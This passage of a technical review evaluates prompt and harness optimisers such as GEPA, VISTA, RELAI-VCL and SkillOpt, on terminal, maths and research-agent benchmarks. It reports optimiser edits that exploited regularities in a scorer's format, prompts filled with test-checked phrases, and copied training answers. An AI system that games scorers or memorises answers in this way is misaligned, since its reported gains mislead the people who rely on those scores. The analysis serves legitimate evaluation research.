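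Optimisers can also lead models to reason before a required JSON object. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, found that prompts from GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad had this effect. The reasoning broke the format but made the answers more accurate, especially once the models had enough room to finish. An optimiser can therefore get round a restrictive format without identifying it as the problem. In the GSM8K run, GEPA's best prompt ruled out this workaround by forbidding any text outside the object.

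The "attribution blind spot" is the claim that a reflector proposes only the causes of failure it is already biased towards. Liu and colleagues sorted GEPA's diagnoses into six categories: reasoning, task instructions, format and syntax, domain knowledge, edge cases and field order. They did this for three seeds with the Qwen reflector, and for the defective seed with GPT-4o mini. In all four settings, none of the diagnoses fell under field order, and the largest category accounted for between 70% and 82% of them.

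Only two of those zeros count as misses, because the repaired seed has no ordering fault to find and the minimal seed has a different fault: it has no field for reasoning. The paper concludes that the blind spot does not depend on the reflector's ability, but it tested only two small models, both far behind current ones, and a stronger reflector might well notice the order.

The reflector may also have had poor evidence. In the adapter's documentation, the example of the reflector's input puts the solution before the final answer, which is the reverse of the order in the required output. If Liu and colleagues kept that layout, the fault was visible only in the prompt itself. The prompt also included a warning that any deviation from its format would cause an error, so the reflector could reasonably have treated the order as a fixed requirement. Including the model's raw output in the traces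 would be an easy way to test this.

"Trajectory opacity" means that GEPA keeps no record of why it made each change. This is true of the method as the paper describes it, and the printed run shows how it could cause trouble. Rewrite 2 requires the answer to be a number, not a string, but rewrite 8 requires a string. None of the experiments removes only the labels from VISTA, so the paper doesn't show how much harm the missing record does.

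The evidence for "transfer fragility" is weakest. Transfer here means moving a prompt to a different model, not to new tasks. One of the paper's diagrams shows accuracy falling from 84% to 14% after such a move, but this seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. The diagrams in which accuracy stays between 12% and 15% for seven rounds also seem to be illustrations, since neither their scores nor their prompts match the printed run. In the measured test, a GEPA prompt optimised for GPT-4.1 mini scored 22.74% on Qwen3 4B, about the same as the defective seed scores there without optimisation. The paper does not report the prompt's GSM8K score on GPT-4.1 mini, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell in the move. The Qwen3 4B score is what one would expect if the prompt simply kept the wrong field order.

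### VISTA and its list of likely faults

VISTA separates diagnosing a failure from rewriting the prompt. One model reads the prompt and the failed runs and proposes three hypotheses, each with a category label, a description and a suggested fix. Another model writes a new prompt for each hypothesis. VISTA runs all three on the same minibatch and sends the one that improves most to full validation, with its label attached. Testing competing diagnoses is a sensible addition, because a plausible explanation of a failure can easily be wrong.

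The labels come from a list that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand. About 10% of the time, VISTA lets the model propose a hypothesis without the list. In 20% of rounds, it instead tries a random restart, in which it discards the current prompt, runs one training problem with a blank prompt, and builds a new prompt from the model's natural output, repeating this until the output can be read.

On the defective seed, VISTA found the fault in its first round. On a minibatch of eight problems, the prompt that put the reasoning before the answer solved six more than its parent, while the other two hypotheses brought no improvement. Validation accuracy rose from 30% to 78%. In the third round, VISTA swapped the two fields in the original seed and reached 86%. The final test score was 87.57%, two points above the seed that Liu and colleagues had repaired by hand.

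However, the first entry on the list reads "The output schema requires the final answer before the reasoning steps". VISTA did not have to discover the fault, only to recognise it from a description. The paper's own tests of VISTA's parts show how much this mattered:

| Method, starting from the defective seed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| GEPA | 13.50% |
| GEPA with random restarts | 15.69% |
| Restarts and three rewrites at a time, without the list | 20.17% |
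| Restarts and three rewrites at a time, with the list | 79.98% |
| Three free hypotheses, without the list or restarts | 22.97% |
| Three hypotheses from the list, without restarts | 85.60% |
| Full VISTA | 87.57% |

Every version without the list stayed below 23%, while both versions that relied on it entirely reached about 80% or more. Restarts made little difference. All three in the printed run failed to improve on the existing prompt. The version that used only the list scored almost six points higher without restarts, but this compares single runs and may be chance.

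The failure of the free hypotheses is good evidence for the blind spot, at least in this small reflector. The model that generated them also repaired the prompt once it had the right label, so it could make the correction but did not propose it without the label. Even the right label did not guarantee a good rewrite. On the minimal seed, VISTA's first attempt under the field-order label solved two fewer minibatch problems than the seed, and VISTA rejected it. A second attempt under the same label solved six more.

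These results show that a checklist helps when the fault is on it, but not that VISTA can find faults its designers did not anticipate. A checklist is still useful, because people who build agents see the same mistakes repeatedly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the list has limited coverage and suggest building future lists from the records of many optimisation runs. A fairer test of VISTA would delete the field-order entry, or plant a fault in the seed that no entry describes.

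## A terminal agent whose prompt filled with lessons from its first tasks

The maths prompts that GEPA wrote contained pieces of training problems. For an agent that works in a computer terminal, GEPA wrote whole lessons named after particular training tasks. RELAI, a company that offers software for improving agents, published this experiment in July 2026. It reported that the agent did slightly worse with the rewritten prompt than with the original once new tasks were added to the test.

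RELAI has a stake in the result, because the experiment compares GEPA with two other optimisers and the one that did best, RELAI-VCL, is its own. In the talk *Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), RELAI's founder, Feizi, presents the comparison as the company's research. RELAI released the prompts and code, so others can check how it set up the two rival optimisers.

### The agent, the tasks and the optimisers

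The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks done by typing commands. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests (Merrill, 2026, *Terminal-Bench*). RELAI used 22 of the 30 tasks labelled hard. The first set had 12 tasks with a 15-minute time limit, including configuring a web server and compiling the game Doom for MIPS processors. The second set added 10 tasks with a 30-minute limit, including breaking an old cipher and planning a DNA assembly.

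The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in a harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a model). The model sent commands through a tool that required a written analysis and plan each time. When the model first declared a task complete, the harness showed it a checklist and required it to confirm. The system prompt was five lines long.

Each optimiser had 200 rollouts to improve this agent on the first 12 tasks, enough to run every task about 16 times. RELAI then tested the three improved agents on all 22 tasks without further changes. Finally, each optimiser had another 200 rollouts to improve its own first-round agent on all 22 tasks.

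All three optimisers used GPT-5.5 to propose changes, but they could change different things:

- GEPA rewrote only the system prompt. A variant that could also edit code never produced a working candidate.
- Meta-Harness edited the harness code. In the original version, which Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Meta-Harness*, a coding agent proposes each change after looking through the code, scores and traces of all earlier candidates.
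- RELAI-VCL (Verifiable Continual Learning) could edit the prompt, the tools and the code. It also rejected any candidate that broke a task the agent could already solve.

### What GEPA wrote

GEPA's first round lengthened the prompt from 5 lines to 103. It added a general workflow checklist and three "important lessons from prior attempts", each of which names a training task. An earlier run of the web server task had returned a "404" error, so the lesson is to make sure that the required file, "commonly 'hello.html'", exists in the folder the server actually uses, typically `/var/www/html/`. The other two lessons are about how to divide the weights, and in what order to send and receive data, in tasks that split a neural network across processors.

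The second round brought the prompt to 195 lines. GEPA kept the three lessons and added two more. One lists phrases, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL", that the tests for a statistics task check for in the program's output. The other gives the exact startup message and image size that the Doom task requires.

GEPA's standard instruction to record niche facts encourages this, though some of the advice in the lessons is more general. The web server lesson begins with advice to read the test script before configuring anything, which could help on many tasks, but it also includes a file name and folder that help on only one.

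### What the other two changed

Meta-Harness did not change the prompt. In the first round, it improved how the harness detects that a command has finished and how it handles malformed tool calls. In the second, it added code that shortens repetitive terminal output, such as installation logs. Neither change refers to a particular task. Lee and colleagues had predicted something like this, because coding models tend to write coherent general procedures and a hard-coded answer is easy to spot in a program.

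RELAI-VCL mainly added a check that runs before the agent may finish. The check looks for test scripts and tries out the result as those scripts would. According to one of its notes, an open port or a working home page is only intermediate evidence, and the agent should request the finished file itself. The note also mentions the Git operations cloning and pushing, so it probably came from the same web server task as GEPA's lesson. Unlike GEPA, which recorded where the file should be, RELAI-VCL recorded how to check that any file is being served.

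RELAI describes its changes as general because they contain no task names or expected outputs. They are general across Terminal-Bench, but some would be of little use elsewhere. In the second round, RELAI-VCL widened its search for test files to include the `/tests/` folder. That may help on any task that keeps its tests there, but it would be useless in ordinary work, which often has no test script. Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark cannot reveal this kind of overfitting.

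### The results

These are the pass rates, with the number of successful trials that each one implies:

| | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 56.8% (25 of 44) | 56.8% (not optimised) | 58.7% |
| GEPA | 70.8% (17 of 24) | 54.5% (24 of 44) | 72.7% (32 of 44) | 66.0% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% (16 of 24) | 68.2% (30 of 44) | 59.1% (26 of 44) | 64.6% |
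| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% (19 of 24) | 72.7% (32 of 44) | 77.3% (34 of 44) | 76.4% |

The counts follow from the percentages. A score of 62.5% on 12 tasks would mean passing 7.5 tasks, so each task must have run more than once. Two trials per task is the smallest number that fits every score in the table.

RELAI's claim that GEPA transferred negatively is based on the difference between 54.5% and 56.8% in the second column, which on these counts is one trial in 44. Agents' scores routinely vary by more than that. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that changing only the computing resources moved a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points, and it recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that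 single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

The second column is also a poor measure of transfer, because 12 of its 22 tasks are the ones that the optimisers had just worked on. RELAI gives one figure for the ten new tasks alone, which is that RELAI-VCL passed 65.0% of trials, about 15 points more than the original agent. That is 13 of 20. Taking 13 from its total of 32 leaves 19, exactly its score on the first 12 tasks, and the original agent's figures fit together in the same way. RELAI therefore seems to have counted the same trials on the first tasks in both columns. If it did this for every agent, subtraction gives the results on the new tasks:

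| | First 12 tasks | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 (65%) |

With GEPA, the agent passed two more trials on the tasks GEPA had seen and three fewer on unseen tasks. The fall on unseen tasks, from 50% to 35%, would be serious if real and is much larger than the 2.3 points that RELAI reports, but two tasks could account for all three lost trials. If both agents had the same true pass rate and the trials were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about two times in five. Negative transfer is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

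The evidence that GEPA transferred worse than Meta-Harness is somewhat stronger, since seven trials separate them on the new tasks. Meta-Harness also did slightly better than RELAI-VCL on those tasks, although RELAI says its own method transfers best. RELAI-VCL leads on the 22 tasks combined only because it scored higher on the 12 it had already practised on.

It is also unclear whether the named lessons caused GEPA's poor result. A file path for a web server is irrelevant to breaking a cipher, but it isn't obvious why including it would do harm. Perhaps the longer prompt distracted the model, or the general checklist made it spend time on unhelpful checks. Rerunning the ten new tasks without the three lessons would be an easy way to find out.

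### The second round

GEPA recovered well when it could work on the new tasks. After the second round, its agent passed 72.7% of trials, which was eight more trials than before and two fewer than RELAI-VCL's agent passed. The two new lessons can directly explain at most four of the eight extra passes, because each lesson concerns one task and each task had two trials. The rest must have come from elsewhere in the prompt or from luck. RELAI kept no unseen tasks for the end, so we can't tell whether the 195-line prompt would transfer better than the 103-line one.

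RELAI concludes more broadly that gains compound only when the optimiser checks for regressions during the search. RELAI-VCL was the only method to transfer well after the first round and then improve in the second. However, it improved only from 32 passes to 34 in the second round, on tasks it had by then practised on, and that is too small a gain to show compounding.

Meta-Harness's decline from 30 passes to 26 is odd for another reason. RELAI reports that every candidate from its second round did worse than the agent it started with, so keeping that agent would have avoided most or all of the fall. Lee and colleagues' version keeps the starting harnesses and their scores in the pool and makes its final choice from the whole pool. The fall may therefore be due more to how RELAI ran the second round than to the method.

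Even so, RELAI's experiment tests changes on ten new tasks, which the original Meta-Harness work did not do on this benchmark. Lee and colleagues searched for a harness using all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and reported its score on the same 89. With Claude Opus 4.6, it passed 76.4%, against 74.7% for one of the harnesses the search started from. The researchers looked for copied task details by hand and with automatic text searches, but argued that the benchmark was too small and expensive to set tasks aside. RELAI's results give some reason to think that changes of this kind carry over to new tasks.

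### Rejecting changes that break a solved task

Most optimisers accept a change if it raises the average score. RELAI-VCL also requires that the change break nothing that worked before. This invented example shows the difference:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Task E | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| Rewrite 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 4 |
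| Rewrite 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 4 |

An optimiser that uses only the average would accept either rewrite. RELAI-VCL would accept rewrite 2 but reject rewrite 1 because it breaks task C.

RELAI suggests that the rule does more than prevent forgetting, because a change that fixes one task and leaves the others intact is more likely to be a real improvement than a shortcut. This may be true of changes that affect every task, but it is less convincing for GEPA's lessons, which begin by naming the task they apply to. An instruction about where to put `hello.html` will rarely break other tasks, so it could easily pass the check. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the rule, since Meta-Harness transferred at least as well without it and RELAI-VCL could edit far more of the agent than GEPA could.

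A better test would keep the optimiser the same and change only the rule for accepting edits. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) did this with an optimiser that edits an agent's written instructions. Its rule compares the old and new instructions task by task, counting wins (newly solved tasks) and regressions (tasks no longer solved) and ignoring ties. It accepts an edit only if the wins outnumber the regressions by more than chance would readily explain. Five wins and three regressions would not be enough, because eight tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads 36% of the time, but eight wins and no regressions would be, because all eight tosses come up heads only 0.4% of the time. The rule can also count a regression more heavily than a win, and cap the share of solved tasks that an edit may break.

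Final scores were higher with this rule in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. This is much stronger evidence for checking regressions than RELAI's experiment. However, Wang and colleagues tuned the rule's three settings on held-out data, while the ordinary rule has no settings to tune. Their rule is also less strict than RELAI-VCL's, since it can accept an edit that breaks a task if the gains elsewhere are large enough.

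A rule that forbids every regression can reject harmless edits by chance. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of ten tasks on any run. If the optimiser runs each task once, an edit that changes nothing has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Giving the agent two tries per task, and counting the task as solved if either succeeds, raises that to 90%. But the more lenient test can miss real damage. An edit that cuts the chance of success on one task from 90% to 50% would still pass that task's check three times in four.

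*HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes this happening to a harness optimiser that had the same kind of rule, with two tries per task, a month before RELAI's study. Each edit can make an agent slightly worse at many tasks without visibly breaking any of them. On a customer service benchmark for telecoms, the optimiser added a "reminder" to the agent's instructions in five successive rounds. The agent's compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The check recorded no regressions, so the optimiser added a sixth reminder, and compliance dropped to 80.7%. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, another agent under the same rule peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and ended at 49.5%.

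The rule relies on test results, so it can also accept edits that exploit the scorer. In a separate GAIA run, *HarnessX* reports an edit that raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%. Most of the newly solved tasks reflected better retrieval, but some passed only because the edit exploited regularities in the scorer's expected format. Nothing had regressed, so the rule did not reject the edit. The problem became apparent from the traces in the next round.

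Another safeguard restricts what an edit may contain. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rejects any edit that mentions a particular task, a test function or a private name from the code under test. Every edit must pair a reusable principle with a condition that the agent can check on a task it has never seen. GEPA's lessons would fail this rule because they name their tasks. A coding agent optimised this way improved from 54% to 66% on a benchmark of software repairs, and Zhang and colleagues report that the gains carried over to held-out tasks. They also changed two other parts of the optimiser at the same time, so the content rule may explain only part of the gains. Such a rule can also miss narrow advice that mentions none of these, such as a bare file path.

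### What happened between the first command and the last

RELAI scored each run only as a pass or a fail, so its study doesn't show which intermediate steps changed. If GEPA's prompt did hurt the agent on new tasks, the agent may have planned badly, chosen worse commands or run out of time. The 30-minute limit could well have mattered. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since given every task in version 4.0 eight hours, and report that leading models now rarely run out of time.

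The traces could narrow this down, because the agent had to write an analysis and a plan with each set of commands. Comparing the plans it wrote under the original prompt with those it wrote under GEPA's would show whether it was following advice meant for other tasks when it worked on the ten new ones. Making the same comparison on the first 12 tasks, where GEPA's pass rate rose, would show whether planning got worse there.

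## A research agent whose prompt memorised its training answers

RELAI's experiment used ten new tasks, too few to show whether GEPA's task-specific lessons did any harm. In October 2026, Lumer and colleagues tested a more extreme case on 500 new tasks. Almost half of the text GEPA wrote for their research agent was training questions with their answers. With the new prompts, the agent still did better on new topics.

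### The agent and its reward

The agent answers factual questions by writing reports with citations. Its orchestrator module plans the work, delegates the research and decides the report's structure. Its researcher module searches a fixed collection of news documents for evidence. GEPA could rewrite both modules' prompts. The seed prompts were 679 and 390 words long, much longer than those in the earlier cases. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the reflector.

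The reward for each report is

R = gate × (0.25 × links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × support + 0.15 × numbering)

The gate is 1 if the report contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms run from 0 to 1:

- Links is the share of citations whose address exists in the collection.
- Relevance is the share whose page is about the claim.
- Support is the share whose page backs the specific claim and its figures.
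- Numbering measures whether the references run in order and match the source list.

Language models judge relevance and support. Code checks links, numbering and most of the answers, and passes only near-miss answers to a language model.

Suppose a report gives the right answer, all its links work and its references are in order, but only 80% of its citations are relevant and only 50% support their claims. It scores 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.79. The same report would score 0 if its answer were wrong.

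Lumer and colleagues grouped the questions by source article and assigned each group to a single set. This gave them 24 training tasks on 12 topics, 24 validation tasks on 12 other topics, and 500 test tasks on another 254 topics. An answer copied from a training task therefore won't help on the validation or test sets, unless two articles contain the same fact.

The training and validation sets were small because of advice from Decagon, a company that sells customer service agents. In *Optimizing GEPA for production*, Wang (2026) reported that 20 to 100 examples worked best on one of the company's classification tasks. With 500 examples, the prompt grew 75% longer and performed 2% worse, because the reflector read more unusual cases and revised the prompt to cover them all. This is a reason to limit the number of training tasks, but not the number of validation tasks, which the reflector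 never reads.

### An answer key inside the prompt

GEPA had 240 rollouts, which produced six candidates besides the seed:

| Candidate | Rewritten from | Module changed | Validation reward | Copied share of orchestrator prompt | Copied share of researcher prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | – | 0.672 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | Seed | Researcher | 0.725 | 0% | 39% |
| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator | 0.795 | 40% | 39% |
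| 3 | 2 | Researcher | 0.867 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 (chosen) | 2 | Orchestrator | 0.874 | 52% | 39% |
| 5 | 4 | Researcher | 0.805 | 52% | 72% |
| 6 | 4 | Orchestrator | 0.840 | 54% | 39% |

The copied material sits under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints". It pairs training questions with their exact answers and source addresses. The answers include a company's product name and the date of a central bank's policy. In the chosen candidate, the copied sections take up about 1,700 of the 3,600 words in the two prompts.

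GEPA's developers expect later rounds to turn copied details into general rules. Here, the copying began with the first accepted rewrite and then increased. But the same rewrites also added general rules, which were to put the answer first, attach each citation to a single claim, check that the cited page supports the claim, cite only addresses in the collection, and number the references in order.

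Across the seven candidates, the copied share and the validation reward rose together, with a correlation of 0.83. The general rules also accumulated over the same rewrites, so the correlation doesn't establish that the copying raised the reward.

### Gains on new topics

In this run, the reward on the validation tasks rose by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On the 500 test tasks, the reward rose by 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), from 0.702 to 0.781. The agent did improve on new topics, but the validation figure overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6.

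Lumer and colleagues repeated the optimisation with two more random seeds. One run gained 0.290 on validation and 0.130 on test, and the other gained 0.147 and 0.112. The average test gain over all three runs was 0.107, so the prompts they examined in detail came from the run with the smallest test gain.

The average also hides many losses. With the chosen prompts, the agent did better on 287 test tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. The agent ran each task only once with each set of prompts, so some of the 147 losses would probably have been gains on a second attempt. Most of the largest losses have a clear cause, however. The new prompts make the agent put its answer first, and it sometimes committed to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged, which could lower a report's score from about 0.9 to 0. On 200 of the test tasks, the new prompts turned 12 wrong answers into right ones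 and 6 right answers into wrong ones.

### Scoring the agent on the questions it had memorised

The copied answers were most likely to help on the training questions, so Lumer and colleagues ran the seed and chosen prompts on all 24 of them, and on 96 new questions about the same 12 topics. The chosen prompts contain the answers word for word for six of these topics.

| Questions | Number | Seed prompts | Chosen prompts | Change |
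|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, topics with copied answers | 12 | 0.606 | 0.695 | +0.089 |
| Training questions, other topics | 12 | 0.783 | 0.874 | +0.090 |
| New questions, topics with copied answers | 48 | 0.559 | 0.630 | +0.071 |
| New questions, other training topics | 48 | 0.627 | 0.781 | +0.154 |
| Test questions on unseen topics | 500 | 0.702 | 0.781 | +0.079 |

The gain on the training questions was about the same whether or not the prompts contained the answers, and it was close to the gain on unseen topics. The share of training questions answered correctly stayed at 92%.

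That 92% probably explains much of the result. The agent already found the right answer to 22 of the 24 questions with its seed prompts, so an answer key could correct at most two. The key also included source addresses, which could have helped with citations, but there is no sign that it did. Several of its entries disagreed with the dataset's correct answers.

The test is small, and its result is less precise than the paper implies. If rewards varied as much from task to task as they did on the test set, the 95% interval for the gain on the 24 training questions is roughly −0.04 to +0.22, so the copied answers could have been moderately useful or slightly harmful. The paper suggests they did slight harm, because new questions gained less on the topics with copied answers than on the others. But that comparison involves only six topics on each side, and the difference could easily be chance.

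Copied material may well help an agent that can't look things up. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, deliberately gave their optimiser the test examples as feedback. Accuracy on those examples was 95.3%, against 73.4% when the optimiser had not seen them. Some optimisers are therefore not allowed to copy. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) has its optimiser keep test inputs and expected outputs out of the prompt, and check each new prompt for copied text before using it. Lumer and colleagues gave their reflector no such rule, but they suggest reducing the reward when a prompt overlaps with the training questions.

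### Removing the answer key

Lumer and colleagues also made a "recipe" version of the chosen prompts by deleting the answer key and two citation examples that contained answers. They ran it on 100 of the test tasks:

| Prompts | Average reward | Gain over seed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.684 | – |
| Recipe | 0.731 | +0.047 |
| Chosen | 0.767 | +0.083 |

The recipe recovered about 57% of the gain. The paper calls it a hand-written baseline and concludes that a practitioner could get most of the improvement by writing down the rules. But the recipe is GEPA's own text with sections removed, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have thought of these rules without the search.

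The recipe's gain is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.011 to +0.106, so 100 tasks aren't enough to show that the recipe beats the seed. The remaining 0.036 could also be due to chance. If it is real, it can't come from looking up answers, because these tasks are on new topics. The deleted examples may have shown the agent how to write a good citation, which would help on any topic.

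The more direct test would be to compare the recipe with the full prompts on the training questions. This would isolate how much the answer key helps on the questions it covers.

### Why the validation gain was so much larger

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.202 and 0.079 to choosing the best candidate on a small set of tasks with a noisy judge. They are right that memorisation doesn't explain it, but their main argument for this is weak. They reason that if memorisation had produced the validation gain, the gain on the exact training questions would have been close to 0.202. But memorisation was already an unlikely explanation before the extra test, because the validation set contains no training questions and shares no topics with them.

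They also argue that the gap varied too much between runs, from 0.034 to 0.160, to measure memorisation. But each run produced different prompts, and the paper gives the copied share for only one run. The share may have been higher or lower in the other two.

The small validation set is a good explanation for the overestimated gain. The change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across test tasks, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The validation gain was about two standard errors above the test gain. An overestimate of this size is unsurprising, especially since GEPA had picked this candidate for its score on those same validation tasks. All three runs overestimated the gain.

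Most of the gap came from three extra correct answers on the validation set, which are worth about 0.1 in average reward. Lumer and colleagues scored the prompts again to obtain the separate terms of the reward. Correct answers rose from 21 to all 24 on the validation set, but only from 89.5% to 92.5% on 200 test tasks. The citation term rose by 0.089 on the validation set and by 0.078 on the test tasks, so the citation improvements transferred almost completely.

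There is much less evidence that the judge's noise mattered. In the second scoring, the chosen prompts still earned about 0.85 on the validation tasks, compared with 0.874 during the search. If inconsistent judging had caused most of the gap, scoring again should have removed most of it. In another experiment, described below, scoring each report three times didn't narrow the gap either. The paper lists repeated scoring as an untried remedy, even though that experiment tried it.

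This kind of gap can appear even without a noisy judge. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran GEPA on a question-classification task that code could score exactly. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2.

### Separate comments or a single number

During the search, the reflector received written comments on each term of the reward, along with the judges' reasons for marking down the weakest citations. Lumer and colleagues tested whether this feedback mattered by running GEPA in four ways, each with two random seeds. They then used the same scoring method for all the resulting prompts on 120 test tasks.

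| Feedback and scoring during the search | Validation gain | Transfer to new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comments | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Separate comments, reward rounded to three levels | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Separate comments, each report scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| A single number | +0.040 | −0.021 |

Finer or repeated scoring made little difference, but transfer disappeared when the reflector received only a single number. The paper calls the separate comments "the causal ingredient" behind transfer.

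The experiment gives fairly good evidence that GEPA does better with separate comments than with a single number, but very little that a single number makes an agent worse. The negative average for the single number comes from only two runs. In one, GEPA accepted no rewrites, so the agent kept its seed prompts. The negative average must therefore come mainly from the other run, whose prompts scored about 0.04 below the seed. With 120 tasks, that difference could be chance.

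The experiment also changed two things at once, because the single-number version removed both the breakdown by term and the judges' written reasons. A version with four separate numbers and no reasons would distinguish their effects on the reflector.

Drchal (2026), in *Object Aligner*, ran a larger comparison with ten random seeds per condition. GEPA optimised prompts for producing structured data, and the reflector received either a score alone or a score with up to five ranked corrections. On a task that required learning an unknown code, the corrections raised the final score of the larger of the two models from 0.62 to 0.96. On a task that required extracting facts from scientific text, they raised it from 0.28 to 0.45. On four ordering tasks, they made almost no difference. Corrections seem to help most when the reflector needs information that it can't infer from the score.

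A research agent's report could have the right answer but earn a reward of only 0.70 because of its citations. Every citation might lead to a relevant page that doesn't support its claim, in which case the agent needs to read its sources more carefully. Or about a third of the addresses might not exist while the other citations are perfect, in which case the agent needs to stop inventing addresses. The reward is the same in both cases, so a reflector given only that number has to find the fault in the trace by itself.

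Separate comments narrow the search for a faulty step, but only the trace can identify it. For example, if a cited page is off topic, the researcher may have written a bad query or chosen badly from good results, or the orchestrator may have attached the wrong source while writing.

### Checking the judges

The agent, the model that rewrote its prompts and the models that judged its work were all from OpenAI, so the gain could have come from fitting the prompts to these particular judges. To check this, one author labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same citations. On the 45 citations that the paper compares, the OpenAI judges' decisions matched the author's labels 80% of the time for support and 78% for relevance. Claude's decisions matched them 80% of the time for support and 91% for relevance.

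Lumer and colleagues then had Claude re-score 12 test tasks. Claude found a gain of 0.129, compared with the original judges' 0.069. Twelve tasks are too few to measure the gain, but these results don't suggest that the gain depends on judges from the same company.

The choice of judge for support is less well justified than the paper implies. It relies on a benchmark of 624 citations with human-reviewed labels, from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). The chosen judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did best on the hard cases that other judges had disagreed on. On the full benchmark, its chance-corrected agreement with the labels was the lowest of eight models, although the differences were small. It also tended to be lenient. This raises the scores of both the old and the new prompts, so most of the error should cancel out when the gain is calculated,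 unless the new prompts led the agent to write more of the claims that the judge wrongly accepts.

### What the reward shows about intermediate steps

All five terms of the reward come from the finished report. The gate and the numbering score give almost no evidence of how the agent worked, and the other three give indirect evidence about the research.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) introduced these three measures and varied the maximum number of tool calls that research agents could make from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% with GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. This suggests that large changes in how an agent searches can have a large effect on support while barely changing the other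 two scores.

Support rose from 0.527 to 0.622 on the 200 test tasks that Lumer and colleagues analysed. This is mild evidence that GEPA did not damage the agent's research, but better writing could also have raised the score. For example, a citation may fail if its sentence makes two claims and the source backs only one. Splitting the sentence lets the supported claim pass without any better evidence. Of the general rules that GEPA added, only the instruction to check each cited page clearly calls for extra work before writing. The others mostly concern what goes into the report.

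The only other evidence about the agent's process is its token use, measured on six questions per set of prompts. The average total rose by 32%, from 146,000 to 193,100 tokens per question, and almost all of the increase was in input tokens. Reports stayed about the same length, and the agent took slightly less time. The paper infers that the agent retrieved more material. But the two prompts had also grown by about 2,500 words, and a system prompt normally counts again with every model call. Over a few dozen calls, the longer prompts could account for much of the increase.

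The search step would be easy to check directly, because each task's identifier encodes the article that the question came from. Counting how often the researcher found that article under the old and new prompts would show whether its searching had improved or got worse.

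## Validation gains that shrink or reverse on new questions

The research agent's rewritten prompts kept about two fifths of their validation gain on new topics. Other rewritten prompts keep none of their gain, or do worse than the prompts they replaced. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra et al., October 2026) reports eight runs, one for each combination of two optimisers (GEPA and SkillOpt), two models and two benchmarks. Seven of the runs changed the model's instructions. All seven raised the validation score, but three lowered the test score.

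### How SkillOpt edits instructions

GEPA replaces a module's whole prompt at each step. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, proposed an optimiser that makes smaller changes. It edits a skill, which is a document of instructions that the agent receives along with its ordinary prompt. SkillOpt repeats these steps:

1. Run the agent with the current skill on a batch of training tasks.
2. Have a reflector read the failures and the successes in separate minibatches and propose edits. Each edit adds, deletes or replaces a piece of text.
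3. Merge the proposals, remove duplicates and advice that fits only one example, and keep the most promising edits, up to a limit (four by default).
4. Run the edited skill on the validation tasks. Accept it only if it scores higher than the current skill, because a tie is not enough.
5. If it fails, keep the current skill and show the reflector the failed edits in later steps, so that it does not propose them again.

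After each pass through the training tasks, SkillOpt also compares the previous skill with the current one on the same tasks. It then writes longer-term advice into a part of the document that ordinary edits can't change, and this advice must also pass the validation test.

In SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues limit the number of edits because an unrestricted rewrite can erase useful rules or overfit to a single failure. They report that SkillOpt had the best or joint best test score in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness they tested, and that it raised GPT-5.5's average over six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. Validation and test scores also moved together during the search, which suggests that the validation step selected skills that generalise.

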